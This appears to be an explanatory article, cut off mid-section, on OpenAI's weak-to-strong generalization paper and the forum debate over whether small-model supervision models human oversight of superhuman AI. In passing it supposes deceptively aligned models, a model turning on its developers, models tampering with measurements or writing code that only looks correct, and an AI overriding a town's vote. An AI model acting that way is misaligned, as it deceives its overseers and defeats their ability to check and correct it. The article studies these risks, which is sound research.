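# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum received OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization paper

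## What did the paper test, and where was it discussed?

Weak-to-strong generalization is an effect in machine learning in which a large model trained on a smaller model's imperfect answers becomes more accurate than the smaller one. The term also covers research on the effect. It dates from 14 December 2023, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reported experiments on language models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They offered the experiments as an analogy for a future problem, in which people have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Readers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites with a strong interest in AI safety, questioned the analogy and several of the results.

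All twelve authors worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company formed in July 2023 to work on aligning superhuman AI and dissolved in May 2024. Ten are credited as primary authors: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Collin Burns, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao, Pavel Izmailov, Manas Joglekar, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu. The other two, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, led the team. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes the paper as the team's first. The same day, the company released code for the experiments and opened a $10 million grants program for outside research on aligning superhuman AI.

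### Why supervision should fail

Companies steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method depends on people recognizing the better answer. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the instructions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Some of the reviewer's labels would therefore be wrong.

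Training rewards a model for matching its labels, even when they are wrong. If reviewers tend to approve code that looks tidy but contains a subtle bug, a model that also approves it gets a better training score than one that flags the bug. This is usually not a problem in ordinary machine learning, because the people who write the labels usually understand the task better than the model does. In *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization*, one of the longer forum responses to the paper, Ansh expects supervision to become less effective as the gap in ability between models and their labelers grows. But Ansh says supervision might still work if labelers only label the cases they are confident about, and that the real pattern in the data could be easier to learn than the labeler's biases.

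One approach is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having AI systems criticize each other's answers in front of a human judge. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight. The Superalignment team studied the alternative of leaving the supervisor weak and relying on the student to generalize well from flawed labels.

This might work because a large model has already learned from an enormous amount of text in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict what comes next. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for. If so, the labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the trainer wants, rather than teach the task from scratch.

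The model is pushed both toward copying its supervisor and toward doing the task properly, and it is impossible to tell by argument alone which influence is stronger. Nobody could test this directly in 2023 because there was no broadly superhuman model to train, and there would be no answer key for grading one on tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

### The experiment

Burns and colleagues moved the whole problem down a level. A small model takes the place of the human, a large model takes the place of the superhuman AI, and the tasks are ones for which correct answers exist. One of their datasets, SciQ, consists of science exam questions. They turned each question into pairs of a question and a candidate answer, which a model has to mark as right or wrong. On a dataset like this the procedure runs as follows:

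1. Split the training data in half. Finetune a small pretrained model on the first half, with the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is right, and some of them point the wrong way.
3. Finetune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student, and it never sees a correct label for the task during finetuning.
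4. Finetune an identical copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

All three models then take the same test, which the researchers grade against the correct answers.

Training one model on another's outputs is an old technique. In its usual form, distillation, a small model is trained on a large one's outputs to get most of the performance in a model that costs less to run. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" instead trains a model on the outputs of a far less capable one. The models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They do not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so by a "GPT-2-level" supervisor Burns and colleagues mean a model about as capable as GPT-2.

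The results could be too optimistic because the researchers repeatedly checked their student models against the correct answers while developing their methods, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could do. As a partial safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### How to read the score

The paper's main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR. It is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student covers:

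PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In an invented example, the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%. The student gained 12 of the 30 points between its supervisor and the ceiling model, so its PGR is 12/30, or 0.4. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

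PGR makes it possible to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it drops the absolute scores. These three invented cases have the same PGR:

| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Student's errors per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 90% | 12/30 = 0.4 | 28 |
| 60% | 64% | 70% | 4/10 = 0.4 | 36 |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 2/5 = 0.4 | 8 |

For a safety classifier, 8 errors in a hundred is very different from 36. PGR is also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is small. One more point of accuracy for the student raises PGR from 0.4 to 0.6 in the bottom row, but only to 0.43 in the top row. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues report the median across datasets, so PGR can be 50% even if the student barely improved on its supervisor on some datasets.

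### What plain finetuning achieved

The researchers call steps 1 to 4, without any additional techniques, naive finetuning. They tried it on three families of tasks, and students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing of model sizes, though the margin depended heavily on the task.

The **language classification** family has 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, converted to two-way choices and balanced so that random guessing scores 50%. The effect was strongest here. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more compute. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. PGR rose with supervisor size, as expected, and also with student size, which is encouraging for anyone worried about students far more capable than their supervisors.

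How much of the gap GPT-4 recovers from the weakest labels is less clear. In the introduction, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap with labels from a GPT-2-level model. Later, they give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The smallest supervisor could be weaker than GPT-2 level, which would reconcile the two figures. But they also report nearly 80% for an improved method and use both descriptions for that result, so they seem to be describing one comparison with two different baselines. For plain finetuning with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, about 25% is the safer figure.

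The improved method adds an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student during training for being confident in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. OpenAI led its announcement with the result from this method, presenting it as a demonstration that a GPT-2-level model can draw out most of GPT-4's capabilities. A reader who saw only the announcement could easily overestimate how well plain finetuning worked.

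EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later observed the basic effect consistently across 21 language datasets using Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, two models that anyone can download, so the effect on language tasks does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

In the chess puzzle task, the model reads the moves of a game up to some position and has to produce the best next move. This format is harder than a two-way choice because the model must generate the move itself. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then supplied its own solutions to another 50,000 for the student to train on. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. If alignment resembles chess more than sentiment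 classification, weak-to-strong generalization would weaken as students become much stronger than their supervisors, which is the situation it is meant to help with.

The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included many chess games, so the large models can solve some puzzles without finetuning. An appendix to the paper shows that finetuning on labels from a much weaker supervisor sometimes made a student worse at chess puzzles than it had been before. PGR doesn't measure this decline, because its formula compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before finetuning.

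The last family of tasks, **reward modeling**, is the closest to how companies train assistants. The data come from OpenAI and consist of conversations with ChatGPT-style assistants, several possible replies for each, and human judgments about which of two replies is better. The model scores each reply, and the difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that the human preferred the second one. The "correct" label is the human rater's preference, and the strong ceiling is how well a large model predicts such preferences when trained on them directly.

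With plain finetuning, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues plot the accuracies on an axis from 60% to 72%, so the whole gap is at most about 12 points, and a tenth of it is around one point. They measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train a chatbot against it, so the experiment does not show how an assistant would behave after learning from such a student.

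Burns and colleagues count the remaining gap between students and ceilings, which is widest in reward modeling, as evidence against relying on present methods. In the December 2023 preprint's list of findings, they wrote that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without additional work. The International Conference on Machine Learning version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), has the same figures for plain finetuning but replaces "will likely" with "may". The softer wording fits the numbers better because a PGR of 10% among 2023 models is a warning about superhuman systems, but applying it to them requires a long extrapolation.

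### The forum threads

LessWrong is a public forum where members post essays and links, comment on them, and vote on posts and comments. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for AI alignment research where only approved members can post directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so a single post can have a page on each site.

The paper cites Alignment Forum posts by John Wentworth and Gordon Seidoh Worley. Leo Gao, one of its primary authors, shared it on the Alignment Forum in a linkpost, a post that mainly points readers to something published elsewhere. Gao's consists of links to the announcement and the paper, followed by the abstract. The Alignment Forum copy shows four comments. In the longest, the commenter doubts that the experiment resembles aligning a superintelligent model. Another is a single line recommending Appendix G of the paper, which explains how the work fits into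 a larger alignment plan. A third is a proposal that the student design test cases for its supervisor to label. In the fourth, the commenter praises the paper, wonders what the confidence loss is doing, and supports the idea of letting the student run experiments.

Commenters on a second linkpost, on LessWrong, raised other issues. One challenged the assumption in Appendix G that researchers can put off the hard philosophical questions about human values. Another suspected that the large models' pretraining data had included the tasks, or something close to them.

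*The weak-to-strong generalization (WTSG) paper in 60 seconds*, a LessWrong post, summarized the nearly fifty-page paper in question-and-answer form for people short on time. Its author had no connection with the OpenAI team and was already working on an extension of the experiments. One commenter, who said they had not yet read the OpenAI paper, compared its results with a paper on how little finetuning changes a base model.

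Two longer responses followed in December 2023. Ansh, with drafting help from Buck, Ryan and Fabien, argued that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization are two approaches to the same problem and that researchers should mix them freely. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (Greenblatt, 2023), posted on 23 December, connects the OpenAI paper to earlier work on the narrower problem of noticing when an AI system has interfered with the measurements people use to check on it. Burns and colleagues thank Greenblatt in the OpenAI paper for feedback on a draft.

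Later posts were less frequent. In January 2025, *Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique* asked whether the term refers to a problem or a method for solving it, after finding that researchers used it for both. The one person who answered took it to mean a research area and a phenomenon, and thought it too unspecific to count as a technique. A critical essay with the same title as the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), followed in November. It argues that the effect must break down once the student is strong enough to learn the supervisor's errors, and it sketches a mathematical fix. A commenter objected to the essay's coin-flip example, and the author conceded that it was badly chosen.

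## Is a small model supervising a large one a fair stand-in for a human supervising superhuman AI?

In a talk a few days before the paper came out, Collin Burns said that alignment researchers had mostly either done theory or run experiments on current models. Those who did theory could aim at the problems they expected from superhuman systems, but they had no experiments to correct their mistakes. Those who ran experiments mostly studied problems that current models already have. Burns and his colleagues wanted experimental data on a future problem that nobody could yet study directly. In this view, a setup is good if its results would look qualitatively the same once superhuman models exist.

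In the small-model experiment, as in human supervision of superhuman AI, the supervisor is worse at the task than the student. Burns and colleagues say this removes one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem, but that others remain. The experiment is also easy to run. It works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, and researchers can test ideas quickly because they don't have to wait for human labelers. Progress could also be useful before superhuman models arrive. If a GPT-3-level supervisor could train GPT-4 to follow instructions well without human labelers, aligning today's models would become simpler and cheaper.

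The analogy also depends on the idea that the supervisor only has to elicit what the student already knows. In a February 2024 talk, Burns and Izmailov said they hoped to use a student that generalizes well from weak labels as a reward model for training other systems, or as a safety classifier that catches dangerous behavior too complicated for people to follow.

Burns and colleagues concede two differences that probably make the experiment easier than the real problem. Future models will likely be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, while GPT-4 had little reason to learn to predict a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's pretraining text also included examples of people doing many of these tasks well, and there will be no such examples for tasks that no human can do. The researchers suggest checking how much such differences matter by having third-graders supervise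 the strongest current models.

The November 2025 essay *Weak-to-strong generalization* extends the worry about pretraining text. Its author argues that if the student does well because it has read examples of people doing the task well, then the best human work in that text is roughly its ceiling. To exceed that, the student would have to rely on how the transformer architecture itself tends to extend patterns, and the author sees no reason to expect those tendencies to be humanlike. The author grants that they are at least somewhat useful, since ChatGPT can give good answers to questions nobody has asked before. If this argument is right, the analogy is more convincing for an AI that does human tasks somewhat better than its supervisors than for one with abilities no person has.

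### Should an AI copy people's preferences?

The longest comment in the Alignment Forum thread raises a different problem, which is whether improving on the supervisor is the right goal. The commenter imagines someone taking the reward-modeling results, where students stayed close to their supervisors, as good news. On this reading, a superintelligent model trained on human preferences would adopt them as they are, rather than treat them as a flawed approximation of some other, "correct" set of preferences and follow those instead. Burns and colleagues count this outcome as a failure.

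Whether the commenter is right depends on the kind of decision. Suppose a town votes to restore its old theater instead of widening a road. An AI that widens the road anyway, because it has worked out what the town ought to want, has overruled the voters, and it would be odd to call that recovering a performance gap. But suppose the town also approves a bridge design because nobody on the council noticed a weak joint. The residents wanted a safe bridge, so approving this one was a mistake by their own standards, and they wouldn't want an AI to learn to repeat it.

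Burns and colleagues are thinking of cases like the bridge. They write that the student should learn what the supervisor intends without copying its mistakes, and OpenAI asks in its announcement whether the strong model will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent". But a small model finetuned on science questions doesn't have an intent in any obvious sense. The researchers know what it should have said because they have the answer key. There is no such key for people's values, so someone would have to decide which disagreements between a person and an AI are the person's mistakes and which are differences in values. PGR can't help with that decision, because calculating it requires settling the correct answers first.

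An audience member at Burns's talk pointed out that the experiments have a known test accuracy, and asked how anyone would know, with human labelers, that the model was generalizing as the labelers intended. Burns called it an excellent question without an obvious answer, and suggested measuring how much the labels narrow down the ways a model could generalize. If several generalizations fit the labels but give very different predictions on new cases, people probably shouldn't trust the result. This could catch some failures before they do harm, but it would miss cases where only one generalization fits the labels and it is wrong, for example because the labels all contain the same human mistake.

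The analogy is easier to defend for questions of fact. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, uses truth as the example in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay on how the paper fits into the team's plans. The idea is to train a model on questions that people can answer imperfectly, and have it generalize the concept of truth to questions they can't answer. A labeler who gets a chemistry question wrong would usually want the model to get it right. One reader of the essay asked whether the method would also work for values such as equality and justice. That is much less clear, because a labeler who disagrees with the model about justice may not be making a mistake.

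### Would anyone train on labels that bad?

The commenter accepts that people would want an AI to go beyond their labels if they knew the outcome they wanted, such as human flourishing, but couldn't tell which actions would lead to it. A rater asked to choose between "Incomprehensibly Esoteric Thing A" and an equally incomprehensible Thing B would press a button more or less at random. But the commenter argues that training on such labels would obviously be a bad idea, and that people would notice they were guessing, stop, and try something else.

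This is right if the labels are random, but labels only slightly better than random can still identify the right rule. Suppose the student already represents whether an answer is correct, and the supervisor labels 1,000 answers, half of them correct, with 60% accuracy and errors scattered at random. The rule "say whether the answer is correct" will agree with about 600 of the labels, while an unrelated rule, such as "say whether the answer is long", will agree with about 500. Chance would usually move either number by only about 16, so the labels are strong evidence for the first rule even though each one is unreliable. At 50% accuracy, both rules would agree with about 500 labels, and collecting more would not help distinguish them.

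The paper's weakest supervisors were in this intermediate range, and their very poor labels could still be worth training on. In the example Burns showed, a GPT-2-level supervisor scored a little over 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4 scored over 80% when trained on the supervisor's labels with the paper's improved method.

The calculation assumes that the errors have no pattern. If they have one, the rule "say what the supervisor would say" could match far more than 600 of the labels, and a student that could learn that rule would be rewarded for copying the errors. Human errors probably have patterns, because people tend to get fooled in similar ways.

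The commenter also assumes that the raters know they are guessing. But a reviewer who approves tidy code with a hidden flaw may feel quite sure the code is fine, and a company with many such reviewers would have no obvious reason to stop. That makes confident mistakes more worrying than guesses, and the commenter's argument doesn't cover them.

People could also avoid the worst labels by labeling only the cases they are sure of, as Ansh suggested. The model would then have to generalize from those cases to the rest, which Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalization and treat as a closely related problem. This setup is arguably closer to how people would supervise a superhuman system than having a weak model label everything, but the paper's main experiments do not test it.

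### Did the reward-modeling experiment separate values from understanding?

If the analogy is about people who want the right things but don't understand the options, then the weak supervisor should also have the right values but understand the task poorly. The commenter, who said they hadn't looked at every section of the paper, rightly doubted that the reward-modeling experiment met this condition.

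When the small model in that experiment picks the wrong one of two chatbot replies, there are at least two possible reasons. It may have learned roughly the right standard but failed to follow a technical explanation in one of the replies, or it may have learned a cruder standard, such as preferring the longer reply. Only the first error resembles one a well-meaning person would make when judging something too hard for them. Burns and colleagues measured how often the models agreed with human raters, which does not distinguish between the two errors.

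The answer key in this task consists of human preferences, so a student scored points for agreeing with a human rater even when a bad reply had fooled the rater. Students lost points for copying the small model's mistakes about those preferences, never for adopting the preferences themselves. This partly resolves the commenter's puzzle about which result would be good news, but it also means that the task closest to real alignment work didn't test whether a model can improve on human judgment.

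A cleaner experiment would use two kinds of supervisor. One would learn from accurate preferences but see only part of each conversation. The other would see whole conversations but learn from deliberately skewed preferences, such as ones that favor flattery. If student models corrected the first supervisor's mistakes, that would support the hope behind the paper. If they also overrode what the second had learned, the commenter's worry about models replacing their supervisors' preferences would look more serious.

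Burns and colleagues list the gap between their good results on language tasks and their poor results on reward modeling as an open question. In one reward modeling experiment, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without any information about which replies people preferred, before training it on the weak labels. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. So part of the problem may have been that the difference between good and bad replies was not salient enough in the student, whatever the supervisor's standard was. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the extra training may also have revealed something about what good replies look like.

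### Why not just tell the model what to do?

The commenter proposes stating the goal in words instead of training on bad labels. Developers would first train the model on a wide variety of instructions, using tasks easy enough for people to check the results. The model would presumably learn to do whatever the instruction says, and developers could then ask it to do a superhuman task well and without hurting anyone. The commenter thinks this would be at least a strong baseline, and presumably better than using preference data that everyone knows is garbage.

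Some of the paper's results support this. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with prompting, in which the model gets a description of the task and perhaps a few examples but no further training. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but prompting the largest models with five correctly labeled examples was competitive with finetuning on correct labels on many tasks. When the five labels came from a weak supervisor instead, prompting the largest students worked about as well as plain finetuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. Only finetuning with the auxiliary confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

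At Burns's talk, an audience member asked whether the strong model would do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns agreed that prompting without examples was competitive for the largest models, but not for smaller ones. Since the analogy is meant to apply to even larger models, this supports the commenter's argument. The paper's models were also only pretrained, and a model with instruction training, as the commenter proposes, might have done better from a prompt alone.

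Burns and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on prompting. They suspect the large models had seen similar tasks in pretraining, and that this helps prompting more than finetuning. They also think prompting tends to produce text a person might write, while finetuning tends to bring out the model's knowledge, whatever its source. The second reason is weaker against the commenter's proposal, because instruction training is itself a form of finetuning.

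A bigger problem for the proposal is how instruction-following would generalize. The commenter thinks a model trained on human-level tasks will learn the obvious rule, "do what the instruction says", rather than learning to follow instructions except when a task requires superhuman intelligence, which they reasonably call a bizarre misfire. But the model could also learn "do what a human reviewer would think follows the instruction", which needs no special exception. As long as reviewers can check the work properly, this rule and the obvious one lead to the same behavior, so the training data fits both equally well. They lead to different behavior on a million-line program that no reviewer understands, where a model following the reviewer-based rule may write code that only looks as if it works as asked.

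So the proposal does not avoid the weak-to-strong problem, because it still involves training a model on what people can check and hoping the training generalizes to what they can't. It does avoid labels that are close to random, which seems like a real advantage. It would also be a useful baseline for any new method, since a technique that does no better than ordinary instruction training plus a clear request isn't adding much.

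The commenter makes an exception for deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training while pursuing some other goal, and says all of these techniques would be equally useless for them. Leike's essay is a partial answer. Leike calls using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks that people can't evaluate a "leap of faith", says they are not a fan of taking it, and warns that a superhuman model would probably recognize the moment as a good one to turn on its developers.

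Leike would rather use the technique as one check among several. Developers could compare a model's claims with those of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods, with its own answers to reworded questions, and with what researchers can learn about its internal workings. Each added check makes it harder for the model to lie consistently. Comparing copies may be weak evidence by itself, since a copy of a deceptive model might deceive in the same way as the original, but it still gives the technique some use in a case where the commenter expected none.

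### What does Appendix G say?

The one-line reply to the comment pointed to Appendix G of the paper, in which Burns and colleagues set out a plan for aligning superintelligence:

1. Wait until a model is capable enough to automate machine learning research, including research on alignment.
2. Align that model well enough to do the research safely and productively, using RLHF, scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization or whatever else works best.
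3. Test whether it really is aligned, for example by trying to provoke bad behavior and by examining its internal workings.
4. Give it a large amount of computing power and have it work out how to align much more capable systems.

Weak-to-strong generalization belongs to the second step. The first model able to automate the research will probably be superhuman in some important ways, so its developers will have trouble judging its work. The appendix lists four abilities they might try to elicit from such a model: recognizing behavior that endangers people, telling true statements from false ones, judging whether an action faithfully follows an instruction, and finding security holes in code. If the resulting model is robust enough, developers could use it as a reward model. Otherwise, they might consult it themselves, as they would an expert who is sometimes wrong.

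This answers part of the comment. Most questions on the list have answers that don't depend on the labeler's preferences. For example, a labeler who misses a backdoor in some code would still want the model to find it. The commenter's suggestion also fits the plan, since the list includes faithful instruction-following. But the appendix doesn't explain why training on weak labels should work better than stating the goal to a model that already follows instructions.

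The plan also rests on several assumptions, which Burns and colleagues set out explicitly:

- Pretrained models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, so they won't start out deceptively aligned.
- The concepts that developers elicit will hold up when they train another system to score well on them, or a small amount of such training will be enough.
- Future models will have some natural concept, such as honesty, that extends to hard cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands.
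- AI will improve gradually enough that somewhat superhuman models can help solve the problem before superintelligence arrives.
- A moderately superhuman model will be able to solve alignment.
- Developers will not have to answer hard philosophical questions about human values before they can align the research model well enough to avoid egregious catastrophes.

They do not claim that these assumptions are true by default, and say that researchers should test them or prepare for them to fail. The assumption about natural concepts is the most relevant to the commenter's worry about preferences. When a model departs from people's labels, it has to do so in a direction those people would approve of if they understood better. Experiments with an answer key can show that students often move toward the correct answer on science questions, but they don't show that a future model's idea of safety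 or honesty would develop in a way that people would endorse.

The appendix gives a factor of 10,000 in compute as an illustrative limit on the gap between the weak and strong sides. Leike explains why this might be manageable. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10. Judging work is easier than producing it, which might add another factor of 10 to 100, and scalable oversight would have to cover about as much again. OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project provides some evidence for the factor for judging. Its labelers could judge the output of models trained with roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as models that wrote about as well as the labelers did.

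Leike calls the total a rough educated guess and reasonably argues that it could be too low because AI abilities are uneven. A model that beats human researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead of them at many. The poor reward-modeling results, even for small gaps, are another reason to doubt that four orders of magnitude would be easy.

### Can the hard philosophical questions wait?

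A commenter on the LessWrong linkpost challenged the last assumption on the list. They argued that even if developers don't need to solve hard philosophical problems, the superhuman research model probably will. They thought that getting the model to solve these problems correctly looked like a very difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization, and they weren't sure how anyone would know whether it had succeeded.

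The objection doesn't contradict what Burns and colleagues wrote. They assume only that the questions can wait until the research model is aligned well enough to avoid the worst outcomes. This is plausible, since people who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree that a research assistant shouldn't sabotage experiments or copy itself onto other computers. The difficulty comes later, when the model has to work out how to align systems far more capable than itself. If that depends on how to combine the values of people who disagree, the model will have to propose an answer, and its human supervisors will have to decide whether to accept it.

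Another person replied that the research model might not need to solve such problems, since its work could be limited to uncontroversial ones such as extending people's lives or making money. This would make the philosophical questions less urgent, but it differs from the plan in Appendix G, where the research model's work is supposed to lead to the alignment of "arbitrarily more capable systems". A company could stop earlier, but it would need some way to make sure that other developers stopped too, or the same questions would arise with someone else's system.

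Leike's more general reason for optimism is that people can often recognize good research they could not have produced. He probably wouldn't have come up with weak-to-strong generalization, but once Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. Recognizing good ideas this way works well in fields where experiments can test them. But philosophers have argued for centuries about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several, and reading each other's best arguments has not settled it. A superhuman model could write a better argument than any of theirs, and its supervisors might still be unable to tell whether it was correct or only persuasive.

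## Did the large models succeed because they had already seen such tasks?

Unlike philosophical disputes, most science exam questions already have public answers. A large language model's pretraining text includes textbooks, quiz sites and forum threads in which someone asks why the sky is blue, someone else answers, and a third person corrects the answer. The model can learn from this text which answers knowledgeable people accept.

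Suppose a small model then labels a set of science answers and gets about 62% of the labels right. When the large model is finetuned on those labels, an easy way to fit most of them is to use the pattern it already learned from the textbooks and threads, so its accuracy rises well above 62%. The labels only showed it that the task was to judge science answers. It had already learned the science from human writing.

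The large models may have succeeded because their pretraining data included examples of people doing similar tasks, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. No such examples would exist for a task that no human can do, such as finding a flaw in a program that no programmer can follow. A superhuman model might be able to do the task anyway, but weak labels couldn't bring out behavior it had learned from human demonstrations. The experiment may therefore have worked for a reason that won't apply to superhuman models.

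Burns and colleagues worry mainly about leakage from similar questions and reworded versions of the tasks in the pretraining text. Some of the exact questions could also have been there, since the language datasets are public. Test sets that resist memorization, such as the ones Anthropic produced in 2026, don't remove the broader problem of similar material if people have already demonstrated the skill elsewhere.

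### The prompting curves

The LessWrong commenter who suspected leakage pointed to the paper's prompting results. They reasoned that if a prompt with five examples recovers most of the performance gap, the strong model doesn't need finetuning, and the weak supervisor is just eliciting knowledge the model already has. They weren't sure that the prompt did recover most of the gap, and they acknowledged that the paper flags the issue.

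The zero-shot prompt for SciQ contained no examples. It introduced a science question and an answer, and included an instruction to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so a good score has to come mostly from pretraining.

For the largest models, the commenter's guess was right and perhaps too cautious. In Izmailov's example from the February 2024 talk, the GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62%, and GPT-4 scored about 90% when trained on correct labels. A prompt would need to score above 76% to recover most of that gap. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models were competitive with the strong ceiling on many of the seven tasks, which implies a PGR close to 1 there.

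But a weak supervisor couldn't provide those five labels reliably. At 62% accuracy, it would get all five right only about 9% of the time, and it would get about two wrong on average. Prompts with weak labels did perform worse than prompts with correct ones. The zero-shot results are better evidence for the comment because they involve no labels, and they also improved greatly with model size.

The smaller models are harder for the commenter to explain. Most of them did poorly when prompted, yet students of those sizes still beat their supervisors after finetuning on weak labels. Leakage may have helped them too, since pretraining on a task can give a model useful internal features before it can respond well to a prompt, but their prompting results aren't evidence that it did.

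The chess results also count against the leakage explanation, because they show that seeing a lot of related human work did not guarantee a good result. The chess games in the models' pretraining data came from players with Elo ratings of 1800 or higher, so the models had seen strong human play, yet plain finetuning worked less well on chess than on language tasks. One possible reason is that the games record the moves people made, while the puzzles ask for the best move.

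### A test without human labels

Burns and colleagues concede that leakage could make their results "overly optimistic" and call for more systematic work on it. For reward modeling, they suggest collecting chatbot replies only from weaker models, so that extra training on the replies can't show the student how a stronger writer would respond. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, but leave this for future experiments to check. In the December 2023 talk, Burns said there were strong reasons to expect prompting to break down in the future, but had no time to explain them.

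They did run one small experiment that avoids the problem. The students were image models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier, which labeled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories of object. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and used AlexNet's labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that works from a model's internal activations. They then tested the students on another 10,000 pictures:

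| DINO model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This is the paper's best evidence that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend on leakage, because the students had never been taught to classify anything. However, people recognize these objects easily, and the differences between a dog and a truck are probably prominent in any good representation of the images. A skill that no human has might be much less prominent in a model. The stronger student also recovered a smaller share of its performance gap, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

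### If the knowledge was already there

Burns and colleagues say they want weak labels to elicit existing knowledge, which is close to the commenter's conclusion. Izmailov defended this aim when an audience member suggested that a weak teacher would eventually run out of useful feedback. He expected pretraining to give a superhuman model a good understanding of things like harmful code, and people would then have to extract that understanding. Burns added that a model that is deceiving someone should know it, so the goal is to get it to say so.

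So the comment describes the method more than it refutes it. But finetuning on weak labels did more than select a finished skill. Despite the errors in those labels, it also made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original large model. After the model was finetuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model finetuned on correct labels.

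The supervisor may also contribute knowledge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. They measured how similar each pair's predictions were after allowing for chance, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. Goel and colleagues conclude that the two models' complementary knowledge matters, and that the usual strong ceiling underestimates what a student could achieve. But the correlation doesn't show which model the useful knowledge came from, because a student that differs a lot from its supervisor might just have more knowledge of its own to elicit.

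The elicitation reply does not answer an important part of the objection. It depends on the strong model having the relevant knowledge and on weak labels being able to bring it out. The language experiments support the second assumption for skills that people have demonstrated many times, but they provide little evidence about skills nobody has demonstrated. Izmailov more or less conceded this when he called the experiments a "toyish version" that used tasks for which pretraining already gives models good representations.

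A method can also fail to elicit knowledge that a model already has. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied ways of getting correct answers from Llama models on tasks that people can't label. When the prompt asked whether political claims were true, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead, because leaning was more salient than truth. In a dataset that mixed math solutions with political opinions, the methods were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the math, and one marked every liberal opinion as correct.

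Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, whose labels might steer a model away from such features. But their results are a reason not to assume that a method will elicit knowledge just because the model has it. The researchers also warn that testing only on standard benchmarks would probably make elicitation methods look better than they are.

### How much pretraining does the student need?

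In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect develops in two open models, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved throughout pretraining. They trained a simple classifier on top of each copy, leaving the copy itself unchanged, to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or more harmless. The training labels came from a supervisor of about one billion parameters, such as Pythia-1B.

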